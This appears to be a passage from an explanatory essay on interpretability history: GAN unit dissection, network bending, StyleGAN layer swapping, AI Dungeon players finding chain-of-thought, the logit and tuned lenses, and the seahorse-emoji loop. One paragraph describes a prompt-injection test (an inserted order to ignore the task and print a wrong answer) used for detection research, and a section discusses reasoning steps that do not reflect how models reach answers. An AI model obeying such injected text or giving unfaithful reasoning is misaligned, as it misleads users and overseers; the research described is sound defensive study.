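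They also found 20 units that accompanied visible flaws and switched them off. Finding the units took a person about ten minutes. On pictures where those units were especially active, a standard measure of distance from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time. The gain was probably smaller on typical pictures, where these units are less active. Even so, no artist's experiment from this period has comparable evidence of cause and effect.

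Klingemann was the first to exhibit pictures from deliberately damaged GANs, and Bau's group was the first to measure what particular units in a GAN do. There is no sign that either influenced the other. In 2020, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, by Bau and others, gave a method for changing one chosen rule in a layer by editing its weights. Klingemann had changed weights at random.

Terence Broad, at Goldsmiths, University of London, had academic training and colleagues, but he wanted to make pictures unlike anything in the training data. In *Network Bending* (May 2020), Broad, Leymarie and Grierson inserted image filters between the layers of StyleGAN2, a face generator from the chip company Nvidia. A filter treats each activation map as a small grey picture and can rotate it, shrink it, thicken its bright areas or multiply its values without changing the network's weights. The name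 comes from circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesizers to get unexpected sounds.

Changing one feature among hundreds usually has little effect on the image, so Broad and colleagues sorted features whose maps had similar shapes into three to five groups per layer. Unlike GAN Dissection, their method needs no labelled images, which helps artists who train models on their own collections. Switching off one group in layer 6 removed a face's eyes, and thickening the maps of a group in the same layer enlarged the nose. Weakening a group in layer 15 drained the colour.

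In the 2021 version of their paper, Broad and colleagues criticise GAN Dissection for relying on switching features off. In a generator of churches, switching off one group of features removed only a small piece of roof, but multiplying the same group by five removed the trees in front of the church. Other features could have made up for the missing group when it was switched off. The example shows that switching features off can miss an effect, but the criticism goes too far, since Bau's team had also forced units on and had tested sets of units as well as single ones. Multiplying by five may also push activations far outside their normal range, in which case the trees' disappearance needn't reveal what the group normally does. Broad and colleagues judged the results by eye and acknowledged that they had not yet run user studies.

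### Swapping layers between two generators

StyleGAN builds a picture in stages, starting from a 4 by 4 grid and repeatedly doubling its width and height until it reaches 1,024 by 1,024. In the summer of 2020, hobbyists on Twitter were mixing the weights of different StyleGAN models. On 19 August, arfafax (2020) posted an animation that blended five of them, including models of human faces, foxes and ponies. arfafax explained that averaging the weights works because all five models were trained further from the same base model, and that it would fail for networks trained from separate random starts.

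Justin Pinkney had already combined models more selectively, taking the coarse layers from a model of photographed faces and the fine layers from one trained on ukiyo-e, Japanese woodblock prints. In the blog post *StyleGAN network blending* (2020), Pinkney writes that the Twitter discussion prompted an obvious variation, taking the coarse layers from the ukiyo-e model and the fine layers from the photographic one. Doron Adler then applied the method to a model trained on a few hundred cartoon faces. Pinkney and Adler's online tool, Toonify Yourself!, went viral that September. Synced's *Indie GAN Interpolation Method Turns Selfies Into Cartoon Characters* (2020) describes them as independent researchers.

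The procedure in Pinkney and Adler (2020), in *Resolution Dependent GAN Interpolation for Controllable Image Synthesis Between Domains*, is short. They copy a generator of photographed faces and train the copy further on about 5,000 ukiyo-e faces or 300 cartoon faces. They then assemble a third network, choosing its weights by the resolution r of each layer:

- if r ≤ r_swap, use the retrained model's weights
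- if r > r_swap, use the original model's weights

With the swap at 16 by 16, the ukiyo-e version has the structure of a woodblock portrait but photographic skin and lighting. The cartoon version has large eyes, a small chin and realistic skin. Reversing the choice for ukiyo-e gives an ordinary face rendered like a print. The same latent vector produces recognisably similar people in the original model and the cartoon hybrid, so the method can also turn a selfie into a cartoon.

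Pinkney and Adler swapped layers in both directions, so their results are fairly good evidence that coarse layers set shape and fine layers set texture. They credit StyleGAN's makers with showing earlier that low-resolution layers control things like head pose and high-resolution ones things like lighting. Bau's group had also already found objects in a GAN's middle layers, and materials and colours in later ones. Pinkney and Adler's new step was to use that division to combine two trained models. Their evidence consists of pictures, including 24 unselected examples from each of four hybrids, with no measurements.

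Pinkney also swapped layers between the face model and one retrained on abstract art. The hybrids suggested that the retrained model mostly used features that had produced the photographs' backgrounds to form the structure of the new images, while the faces had moved out of frame. Pinkney wrote that analysing the weights and activations could probably establish such details, but that swapping layers was "quite a simple and pretty way of getting an intuition".

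Academics did some of that analysis a year later. *StyleAlign* (2021) found that the layers change much more when the new images are very unlike the old ones, which makes swapped layers fit together badly. For smooth transitions it proposes averaging all the weights, as arfafax had done on Twitter. It also mentions that Pinkney and Adler suggested blending the fine layers gradually but had not tried it. Arfafax had posted an animation on 23 August 2020, along with the code, that blended coarse, middle and fine layers at different rates. Pinkney's blog post credits arfafax by name, but his paper with Adler mentions only experiments by "the community on Twitter", so a researcher who read only the paper could easily have missed arfafax's experiments.

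### The same ideas in newer image models

According to Elliott's *CLIP Art and The New Aesthetics of AI* (2022), artists were growing tired of the look of GAN pictures by 2021, and many turned to CLIP, which let them search a latent space with text. The diffusion models that replaced GANs start from random noise and remove it step by step. This starting noise has the same geometry as a GAN's latent vectors, and *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) already used slerp to move between two noise samples. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) later supplied some of the missing theory by showing that slerp preserves the distribution of the noise as the number of dimensions tends to infinity.

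White's correction is incomplete when many images are involved. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, converted photographs of tree frogs back into noise with Stable Diffusion, an open-weights image generator, and averaged the results. Plain averages gave washed-out pictures, as expected. Restoring the usual length worked for a few photographs but failed for dozens. The recovered noise contains a small bias, d, that all the samples share. Averaging N samples shrinks their random parts by a factor of √N but leaves d alone, and restoring the length then multiplies everything by √N:

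result ≈ √N · d + ordinary noise

With 64 photographs, the bias becomes eight times as large. Their remedy averages the mean of each channel separately, without enlarging it, which measurably improved the pictures even with fewer photographs.

White hoped to design a latent space in which straight lines would work. The model in *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) comes close, since its images stay natural along straight lines where those from earlier designs deteriorate. Other recent models still need the arc. *Representation Learning via Composite Subspace Flow Matching* (2026) uses slerp in 128 dimensions for White's original reason. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) applies the same concern to training. A common method trains a model to follow straight lines from noise to images, and the paper proposes working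 on a sphere instead.

Network bending has also moved to newer models. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) applies it to diffusion models in ComfyUI, a program popular with hobbyists. *AttentionBender* (2026) cites Broad's work as its most direct precedent and alters the attention that links the words of a prompt to parts of a video. In *Real-Time AttentionBender* (2026), adding equal amounts of noise to early, middle and late layers of a video model had effects ranging from coarse geometry to fine detail. This resembles what Pinkney and Adler saw in StyleGAN. However, StyleGAN's early layers have to work coarsely because its grid starts small and grows, whereas transformers of this kind normally keep the same resolution throughout. The evidence is again pictures judged by eye. Hobbyists have since rearranged the layers of language models too, mainly by repeating them.

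## Game players and step-by-step reasoning

Players of AI Dungeon, an online text adventure, could only type messages to the model and often didn't know which model they were using, whereas the artists who examined StyleGAN's internals had its weights on their own computers. In July 2020, some players noticed that a character in the game could often solve an arithmetic problem if they led it through the steps, although the same model usually failed when asked for the answer outright. Getting a model to write out its steps before it answers is now called chain-of-thought prompting, and AI companies have since trained their models to do it unprompted.

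### AI Dungeon in July 2020

The programmer Nick Walton released the first version of AI Dungeon in April 2019, after a hackathon. According to *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a history of the game, this version used a GPT-2 model from OpenAI with only 117 million weights, and its stories soon stopped making sense. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* reports that the Utah start-up Latitude launched a fuller version that December, and that OpenAI gave the company early access to a much more powerful model the next summer. Latitude offered this model, a version of GPT-3, to subscribers under the name Dragon. Most people had to wait for OpenAI's permission to use GPT-3 directly, so subscribing to the game, which included a free week, was a quick way to try the model.

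A player typed what their character did or said, and the model continued the story. Players could also write their own opening, and some used this to set up conversations that had nothing to do with an adventure. In July 2020, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a reader's email about these players in a post titled *GPT-3, etc*.

Arithmetic was an obvious thing to try because GPT-3 was bad at it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Players found that it did better when it played a fictional character who worked through the problem in conversation. In a well-known example, the character was Holo, a wolf girl from an anime series. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted a dialogue of this kind on 17 July with the comment "Seems to work", and later that day posted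 another in which the character tried possible answers one by one.

Two later accounts differ slightly on who deserves credit for the trick. Alex Reisner (2026), in The Atlantic's *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, credits gamers on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publicised the trick in 2020, credits early users of both AI Dungeon and OpenAI's own interface in *NN Inner Monologue*. Either way, they were outsiders with no research post and no access to the model's weights or activations.

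### How much the dialogues could prove

AI Dungeon was an unreliable way to test GPT-3. On 2 August 2020 Walton warned people who were using the game for this that the first reply to any custom opening came from GPT-2, to stop people getting free access to OpenAI's model. Latitude had also trained its version of GPT-3 further on adventure stories. This probably made the model look worse than it was. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would fail, but when another researcher gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

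However, players' selection of replies made the model look more capable than it was. The game had a button for replacing a reply, and one user who asked a character maths questions reported pressing it whenever the first couple of answers were wrong or incoherent. Others couldn't reproduce the impressive conversations they had read. One collector of GPT-3 stories included an anecdote about a character who used her own fake wolf ears to explain formal logic, but warned that it came from an anonymous poster and might be invented.

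Some of the reasoning could also come from the player. In a forum post from the same month, a user explained how to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means taking off the first number, adding it to a running total and repeating with the rest. GPT-3 first suggested the two parts of the procedure, with some correction. The user then ran two copies, one to pick out the first number and one to keep the total, and carried the results between them. The copies made mistakes with larger sums, and a full run required replacing two replies. One reader commented that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those where the human's contribution was hardest to see. The user had decided what each copy should do and when to stop, so the result is better evidence that GPT-3 could carry out small steps than that it could organise them.

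Role-play alone wasn't enough, because the intermediate results also had to appear in the text. Another user offered a character $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses, and looked for characters the story described as good at mathematics. In the replies, Bob had usually written the correct answer on the blackboard, but the answer itself wasn't given. A writer can state that a character solved a problem without including any of the solution, and a model that continues stories can produce the same kind of text.

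### Why writing the steps helps

GPT-3's 96 layers run once for each token. Everything the model works out between reading a question and producing the first token of an answer has to fit into that single run. The model can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation in which each step depends on the one before can be at most 96 layers long. A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even when the information comes from another token through attention.

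To work out 47 × 36 on paper, you might write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and add the two to get 1,692. A model that has to answer immediately must do the equivalent in one run through its layers. But if it first writes "1,410", that number becomes part of the text, and attention can fetch it from the first layer onwards in later runs, so all 96 layers are available for the next step. In this design, a result from the last layer can get back to the first only by being written as a token, so the text serves as working memory. Running the same layers repeatedly also allows more steps in sequence, which appears to be the idea behind the "recurrent depth" that Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes in OpenAI's Astra model.

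Branwen adds a simple model of errors. If a problem has n steps, each with probability P of being right, and any mistake ruins the answer, then

probability of a correct answer = Pⁿ

A modest improvement in each step makes a large difference to the final answer. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its answer is right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 0.99⁵ = 95%. Branwen suggests that getting the same improvement without written steps might take a model more than ten times the size.

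The working-memory argument, not the formula, explains why writing a step down should make it more reliable. A model that can look up "1,410" has an easier task than one that must compute it and use it in the same run. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches one, so it underestimates the success rate of a model that checks its work. But it helps explain why small models gained little from the trick. At 60% per step, a model gets all five steps right only 8% of the time, even if it writes them out.

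Branwen guesses that GPT-3 didn't show its working without encouragement because people seldom write that way. In internet text, an answer usually follows a question, so a model that imitates this text will usually go straight to the answer. A conversation with a patient, clever character changes what kind of text is likely to come next.

Two years later, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tested which parts of a step-by-step prompt mattered. They gave three worked additions as examples to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code, then tested it on 100 pairs of numbers for each length. When the numbers were written normally, the written steps didn't help overall. The model had probably learned its own way of adding from the many sums in its training text, and that method was unlikely to go digit by digit because GPT-3's tokens often contain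 several digits. When they put commas between the digits, the usual prompt, with only questions and answers, failed, while the prompt with written steps did much better.

The intermediate values mattered most. Accuracy fell when the steps left out the digit to write and the digit to carry, and also when the examples didn't label which number was the carry. Starting the prompt with "I am a perfect calculator" rather than "I am a robot" made little or no difference. This suggests that the players' characters helped mainly by getting the model to write out steps, not because playing someone clever improved its arithmetic. The evidence is indirect, since these prompts contained worked examples and the players' prompts usually didn't.

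### From the game to the research literature

People who followed the enthusiasts' experiments were the first to describe the trick in an academic paper. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that a prompt often works by indicating which task the model should do rather than by teaching it the task. They recommended having the model spread its reasoning over several steps, and suggested starting it with the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They cited KaryoKleptid's posts. They demonstrated the sentence on an example but didn't measure how much it helped.

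Nye and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, published measurements that November in *Show Your Work*. They called the written steps a scratchpad and tested it on long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting what short programs would do. For polynomials, they compared prompts with and without worked steps, then made the same comparison with models they had trained on the task.

Wei and colleagues (2022), also at Google, gave the method its present name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight examples, worked out in ordinary sentences, in the prompt and tested several models on school-level word problems. The examples improved results only in models with about 100 billion weights or more.

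They also tested two other explanations. One was that the extra tokens helped only by giving the model more computation, so they had it write a row of dots before answering. This did no better than answering directly. The other was that the worked examples just reminded the model of relevant facts, so they put the reasoning after the answer. That didn't help either. Both results fit the working-memory explanation, in which the model has to write down something useful before it answers.

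In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima and colleagues dropped the worked examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." Of the academic experiments, this is the closest to what the players had done.

| Test | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nye: polynomials, prompting only | 9% | 20% |
| Nye: polynomials, after training | 32% | 51% |
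| Wei: school word problems, eight examples | 18% | 57% |
| Kojima: the same set of word problems, no examples | 10% | 41% |
| Kojima: simpler word problems, no examples | 18% | 79% |

Wei and Kojima used different models, so their figures don't show how much the eight examples helped. A few weeks later, Akyürek and Akyürek tried two prompts like Kojima's sentence on their addition problems, and neither worked.

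### Who was first

The players have a good claim to being the first to notice that a general language model, with no further training, solves problems better when prompted to write out the steps. Their posts are dated July 2020, 16 months before Nye's paper and 18 months before Wei's. Branwen writes that several academic groups have since "rediscovered" the trick.

The broader idea is older than the players' discovery. Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra questions with solutions written in ordinary language. They trained a network to write a solution and then choose among five answers. It was right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Wei and colleagues credit this paper with pioneering the use of written rationales for mathematics. Ling's group had to train a network specifically for this, while the players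 found that a model built only to continue text could already do it. Much of the disagreement comes from giving these two different discoveries the same name.

The players also did not run a controlled test, asking the same questions with and without step-by-step reasoning and counting every answer. Ling's group had compared networks trained in different ways, but Nye's appears to be the first such test of prompting alone. Kojima and colleagues make a similar distinction when they cite Reynolds and McDonell's sentence but note that nobody had evaluated it across a range of tasks.

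The gamers' influence is the hardest part to establish. Reisner claims that the industry is "just copying" their trick. We can trace a route from KaryoKleptid's posts to Reynolds and McDonell, and from them to Kojima, whose sentence closely resembles theirs. The citation shows that Kojima's group knew the earlier sentence, but it doesn't show that they got their own from it. Wei's paper presents its method as a combination of Ling's line of work with the prompting that OpenAI had introduced for GPT-3. Akyürek and Akyürek describe the same origins and don't mention the game. In July 2026, three months after Reisner's article, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still dated the discovery of chains of thought to 2022.

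In an online debate after ChatGPT appeared, one side argued that the idea of having models write out their steps had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that AI would have advanced faster if it had spread sooner. A critic replied that anyone would try this with a model that was bad at mathematics. The critic said that people in laboratories had discussed it many times, and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

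The last point is only partly right. The players had shown that GPT-3 was good enough in July 2020, but hardly any other model was, so few researchers outside OpenAI could have done much with the idea. The critic's claim about private discussions is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. A stronger reason to think that laboratories would have found the effect anyway is that OpenAI was training models on written solutions to word problems by 2021, in the tradition of Ling's work. The players were the first to notice the effect in a prompted model, but nobody has produced evidence that the work at Google copied them.

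### Whether the written steps are the real reasoning

A player who saw Holo work through a multiplication and get it right could reasonably conclude that the steps had helped. The game offered no way to check the further, natural assumption that the steps recorded how the model had found the answer. Claude gave its inaccurate account of adding 36 and 59 only after it had answered, whereas steps written before an answer can affect that answer because the model reads them back. Even so, they can leave out part of the computation or include things that don't affect the result.

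Researchers can test whether written steps affect a model's answer by removing or changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes. A 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine, examined leading open-weights models on mathematics questions. It found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy. Such steps aren't necessarily misleading, since a model, like a student, may be checking a result that is already correct. But a reader can't tell from the text alone which steps affected the answer.

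In other experiments, the content of the steps hardly mattered. A group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of accuracy on a formal reasoning task. A 2024 paper from New York University showed that rows of dots could sometimes replace written steps, apparently contradicting Wei's result. The results probably differ because Wei's group asked an existing model to write dots, whereas the New York group trained small models specifically to use them.

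Training matters more to written reasoning now because, since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained models to write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the user doesn't ask for one. They typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, the steps don't have to be an honest account of how the model reached it, or even be readable. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of such training encouraging faithful steps were "not very high".

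Step-by-step reasoning clearly improves accuracy. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who doubts that the text is always faithful or even useful, lists this improvement first in her summary of what researchers know about the method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objects that some of the critical studies tested models that are now obsolete. The published tests may well not apply to the newest systems, but outsiders have little chance of finding out, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. In 2020 a player could read every word the model wrote on the way to an answer. Doing that with a reasoning model today generally requires one with open weights, like those the Northeastern and Berkeley researchers used.

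## The logit lens: reading a language model layer by layer

Anyone with a language model's weights can look for its next token before the model has finished computing it. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described a simple way to do this in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nostalgebraist, who gave no affiliation, had noticed that this was possible while working with GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published. The post called the method the logit lens, after logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Five years later, the lens featured in a popular explanation of why chatbots fell into loops when users asked them for a seahorse emoji.

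### How the lens works

In the largest GPT-2, the residual stream for each token is a vector of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers add to it in turn. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, shifting and scaling its entries to give them an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies the result by the output (or unembedding) matrix, which contains a vector of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that token's vector in the matrix by the normalised vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

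The logit lens applies these last steps to the residual stream after an earlier layer and skips all the layers in between. If h is the residual stream after that layer and W is the output matrix, then

model's scores = W · norm(h + outputs of all later layers)

lens scores = W · norm(h)

The lens therefore shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

An invented example with three tokens and three-number vectors shows the arithmetic. The prompt is "The capital of Japan is", and after a middle layer the residual stream is (5, 3, 1). The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so normalising gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the output matrix's vector for "Tokyo" is (1, 2, 0), the score for "Tokyo" is 1 × 1.22 + 2 × 0 + 0 × (−1.22) = 1.22. The vector for "the" is (2, 0, 0), which gives a score of 2.45. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each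 score and divides by the total. The later layers then add (−2, 4, 1), which makes the final vector (3, 7, 2), and the same steps give the last column:

| Token | Vector in the output matrix | Lens at the middle layer | Model's final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0, 0) | 77% | 4% |
| Tokyo | (1, 2, 0) | 23% | 95% |
| banana | (0, 0, 2) | under 1% | 1% |

### What it showed in GPT-2

Nostalgebraist tried the lens on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next gave words of roughly the right kind, and later layers gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million", but the model finally predicted a comma (the right answer was "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually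 among the leading candidates.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so before the first layer the lens returns the current token. After even one layer, though, the current token was almost never the top guess. This surprised Nostalgebraist, who had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the later ones to shift gradually toward the output. Nostalgebraist speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space".

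One of the post's own examples showed that the model must have kept information about the input in some form that the top guesses didn't reveal. In a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last layers. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as with the output. The sudden change after the first layer was still there, but it was smaller. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" ranked especially high.

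Nostalgebraist added these results to the post and guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. This didn't explain every case, since the model didn't preserve the pieces "G" and "PT" well even though they were also new to the passage. The original observation holds for GPT-2 in a weaker form. The input token soon stops being the top guess, but traces of it remain.

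A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the lens would then produce gibberish. Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever a layer doesn't change stays in the same coordinates. Training also penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones (one change of 10 has a penalty of 100, but ten changes of 1 have a total penalty of 10). These arguments are reasonable, but the post didn't test them, and they make the abrupt change after the first layer harder to explain.

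A commenter later found that *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, a paper about BERT, an earlier transformer, had described essentially the same technique a few months before the post. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still routinely credit the lens to nostalgebraist's pseudonymous post rather than to the academic paper.

### Where it fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models and found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, another family of open models. Sending the middle vector through the model's last layer before applying the output matrix helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, reported similar trouble with BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half the layers of both models, the lens's top guess was often the input token, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had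 seen in GPT-2. So the input vanishes in GPT-2 and perhaps some similar models, but not in transformers in general.

The logit lens can mislead partly because it treats the skipped layers as if they added nothing. If those layers always add roughly the same large vector, the rest of the model can come to depend on it, and leaving it out distorts the prediction. Belrose and colleagues measured how far the lens's average predictions were from the model's own, on a scale where 0 bits means identical. For a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The corresponding gap between the final predictions of two separate models, one with 160 million weights and one with 12 billion, was only 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore rise from layer to layer in the lens because the lens gave it too low a probability at earlier layers, rather than because the model computed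 more evidence for it.

The other problem is that the lens assumes middle layers use the output layer's coordinates. If a model stores "Tokyo" along one direction at layer 10 and along another at the end, the output matrix will decode layer 10 incorrectly. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that decoding the middle layers directly was right only about 5–8% of the time. A learned correction for each layer raised accuracy to 30–36%.

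Even a lens with the right coordinates can mislead. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for people without specialist training, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Information that the model uses later may never appear as a top token.

### The tuned lens

The correction comes from Belrose and colleagues, who were mostly at EleutherAI and FAR AI. Their tuned lens adjusts the vector before the usual last steps:

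tuned lens scores = W · norm(A · h + b)

Each layer has its own A and b. The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector into the output layer's coordinates, and b is a constant that makes up for what the skipped layers add on average. Training starts with an A that changes nothing, so the tuned lens starts out very close to the logit lens. Training then adjusts A and b, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the predictions come as close as possible to the model's own final predictions on ordinary text. The target is the model's predictions, not the words that actually came next, so training doesn't push the lens to learn things about language that the model hasn't learned. Training A and b for every layer takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards.

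Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on several families of models, the largest with 20 billion weights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction leaves open. The tuned lens had consistently much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and less bias. They also tested it on Vicuna, a chatbot made by training LLaMA further. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself.

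The lens might predict well because its trained correction uses patterns in the vector that the later layers ignore. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's predictions. They erased each direction from the model's residual stream by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. At one layer of a model with 410 million weights, directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean exactly the same order). No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

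In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the contents of the ten most important directions with values from a different text, and checked whether the lens's predictions changed in the same way as the model's. The changes matched more closely in later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This is good evidence that the tuned lens uses information that affects the model's output. However, the second experiment used a model with only 160 million weights, and neither result shows that this is also true of a model with 20 billion.

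They also tried using the lens to detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. They added an instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer, then recorded how the model's predictions changed from layer to layer. Standard anomaly-detection software used these records to detect the attack almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a method that used the middle layer's activations without the lens did at least as well on every task but one.

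The paper thanks nostalgebraist for discussions that led to it, so the connection between the blog post and the later research is much better documented than it is for the AI Dungeon players.

### Lenses in 2025 and 2026

Training a lens to match the final answer has a drawback. On a problem that takes several steps, the lens may learn to show the answer as soon as it becomes predictable and miss the intermediate results. Anthropic's researchers make this criticism in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and found the tuned lens less useful than the original for examining internal computation. They propose a third version, the Jacobian lens:

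Jacobian lens scores = W · norm(J · h)

The matrix J records how a small change to each entry of the middle vector changes the final vectors for that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the middle vector unchanged. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though Claude wrote neither. In another, they asked Claude to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced that component of the vector with the one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby.

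The Jacobian lens may not work on every model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, describes a failed attempt to replicate it on GPT-2, which is much older and less capable than the Claude models Anthropic studied. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the lens will probably be useful mostly for generating hypotheses, and will produce many false positives.

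The original lens remains popular because it needs no preparation. Jaturong Kongmanee, an independent researcher in Toronto, used it on GPT-2 in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025) to study how the position of relevant information in a long prompt affects predictions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the lens to find where models suppress the correct answer when they miscount the letters in a word. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applied the logit and Jacobian lenses to AI agents that give in to a majority, and found that the agents still represented their original premise.

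Researchers now tend to be careful about what such readings prove. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, used the lens only on the last ten layers and didn't treat the results as direct evidence of cause. A well-known study by Wendler and colleagues used the lens to test whether Llama-2 passes through English internally when the prompt is in another language, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists it among the lens's main applications. Students in a course at Northeastern University reproduce that study with a lens program that requires no coding, then have to design experiments that could rule out other explanations, for instance that the result is an artifact of how the model splits text into tokens.

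### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard set of characters that computers use to exchange text, has no seahorse emoji. In September 2025, many people discovered that ChatGPT answered that there was one. A typical reply gave a unicorn in place of the seahorse, then an apology, then a dragon, a shrimp and a horse, each presented as the correct emoji. *Seahorse Benchmark*, a website that scored models on the question, traces the craze to a post on X by the user @arm1st1ce on 6 September. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits the discovery to an X post by Theia Vogel instead.

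Vogel is a programmer and AI researcher who studied computational linguistics, has done independent research on a grant of computing time, and maintains a free software library for steering language models. Vogel had far more expertise than most of the users posting screenshots. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Vogel used the logit lens on an open model to explain the loops.

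The output matrix turns the vector built by a model's layers into a score for each token. To produce a fish emoji, the vector has to give that emoji's token a high score, and Vogel argued that such a vector is roughly a "fish" part plus an "emoji" part. A model that treats the seahorse emoji as real builds "seahorse" plus "emoji" in the same way, but the output matrix has no entry for that emoji. The output step can only choose among existing tokens, so it picks the one with the highest score, such as the fish or horse emoji. Glitch tokens are the reverse case, since they have an entry but rarely appeared in training.

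The model loops because it then reads its own output. The text introduces a seahorse but shows a fish, so a likely continuation is a correction followed by another attempt, which runs into the same gap in the output matrix.

### What Vogel's lens could show

The lens readings are direct evidence that the open model's middle layers contained information related to seahorses and emojis before the model printed the wrong emoji. This counts against the simplest alternative, that the model confused a seahorse with a fish from the start. A model that tries to print a seahorse emoji will certainly print something else.

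The readings don't directly show that the vector is a sum of two parts. The lens ranks individual tokens, and no token stands for a seahorse emoji, so a person has to infer the combination from the related tokens that do appear. The last step, in which the model outputs the closest existing token, is also partly inferred. The highest-scoring token is always the most likely to be chosen, but late layers might have separately learned to replace seahorses with fish, and the result would look the same.

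An experiment like Anthropic's soccer and rugby swap could help settle this. If a researcher removed the "seahorse" part at a middle layer, put in "whale" and got a whale emoji, that would be strong evidence that the model combines the two parts as Vogel describes. If the model still produced a fish, that would count against Vogel's explanation.

Applying the result to ChatGPT requires another assumption, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights that a lens needs. GPT-5 is probably similar enough for the explanation to carry over, since it behaved as the explanation predicts, but the Clock and Pizza networks show that similar behavior doesn't prove the mechanism is the same. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies whether an open model can stand in for a closed one.

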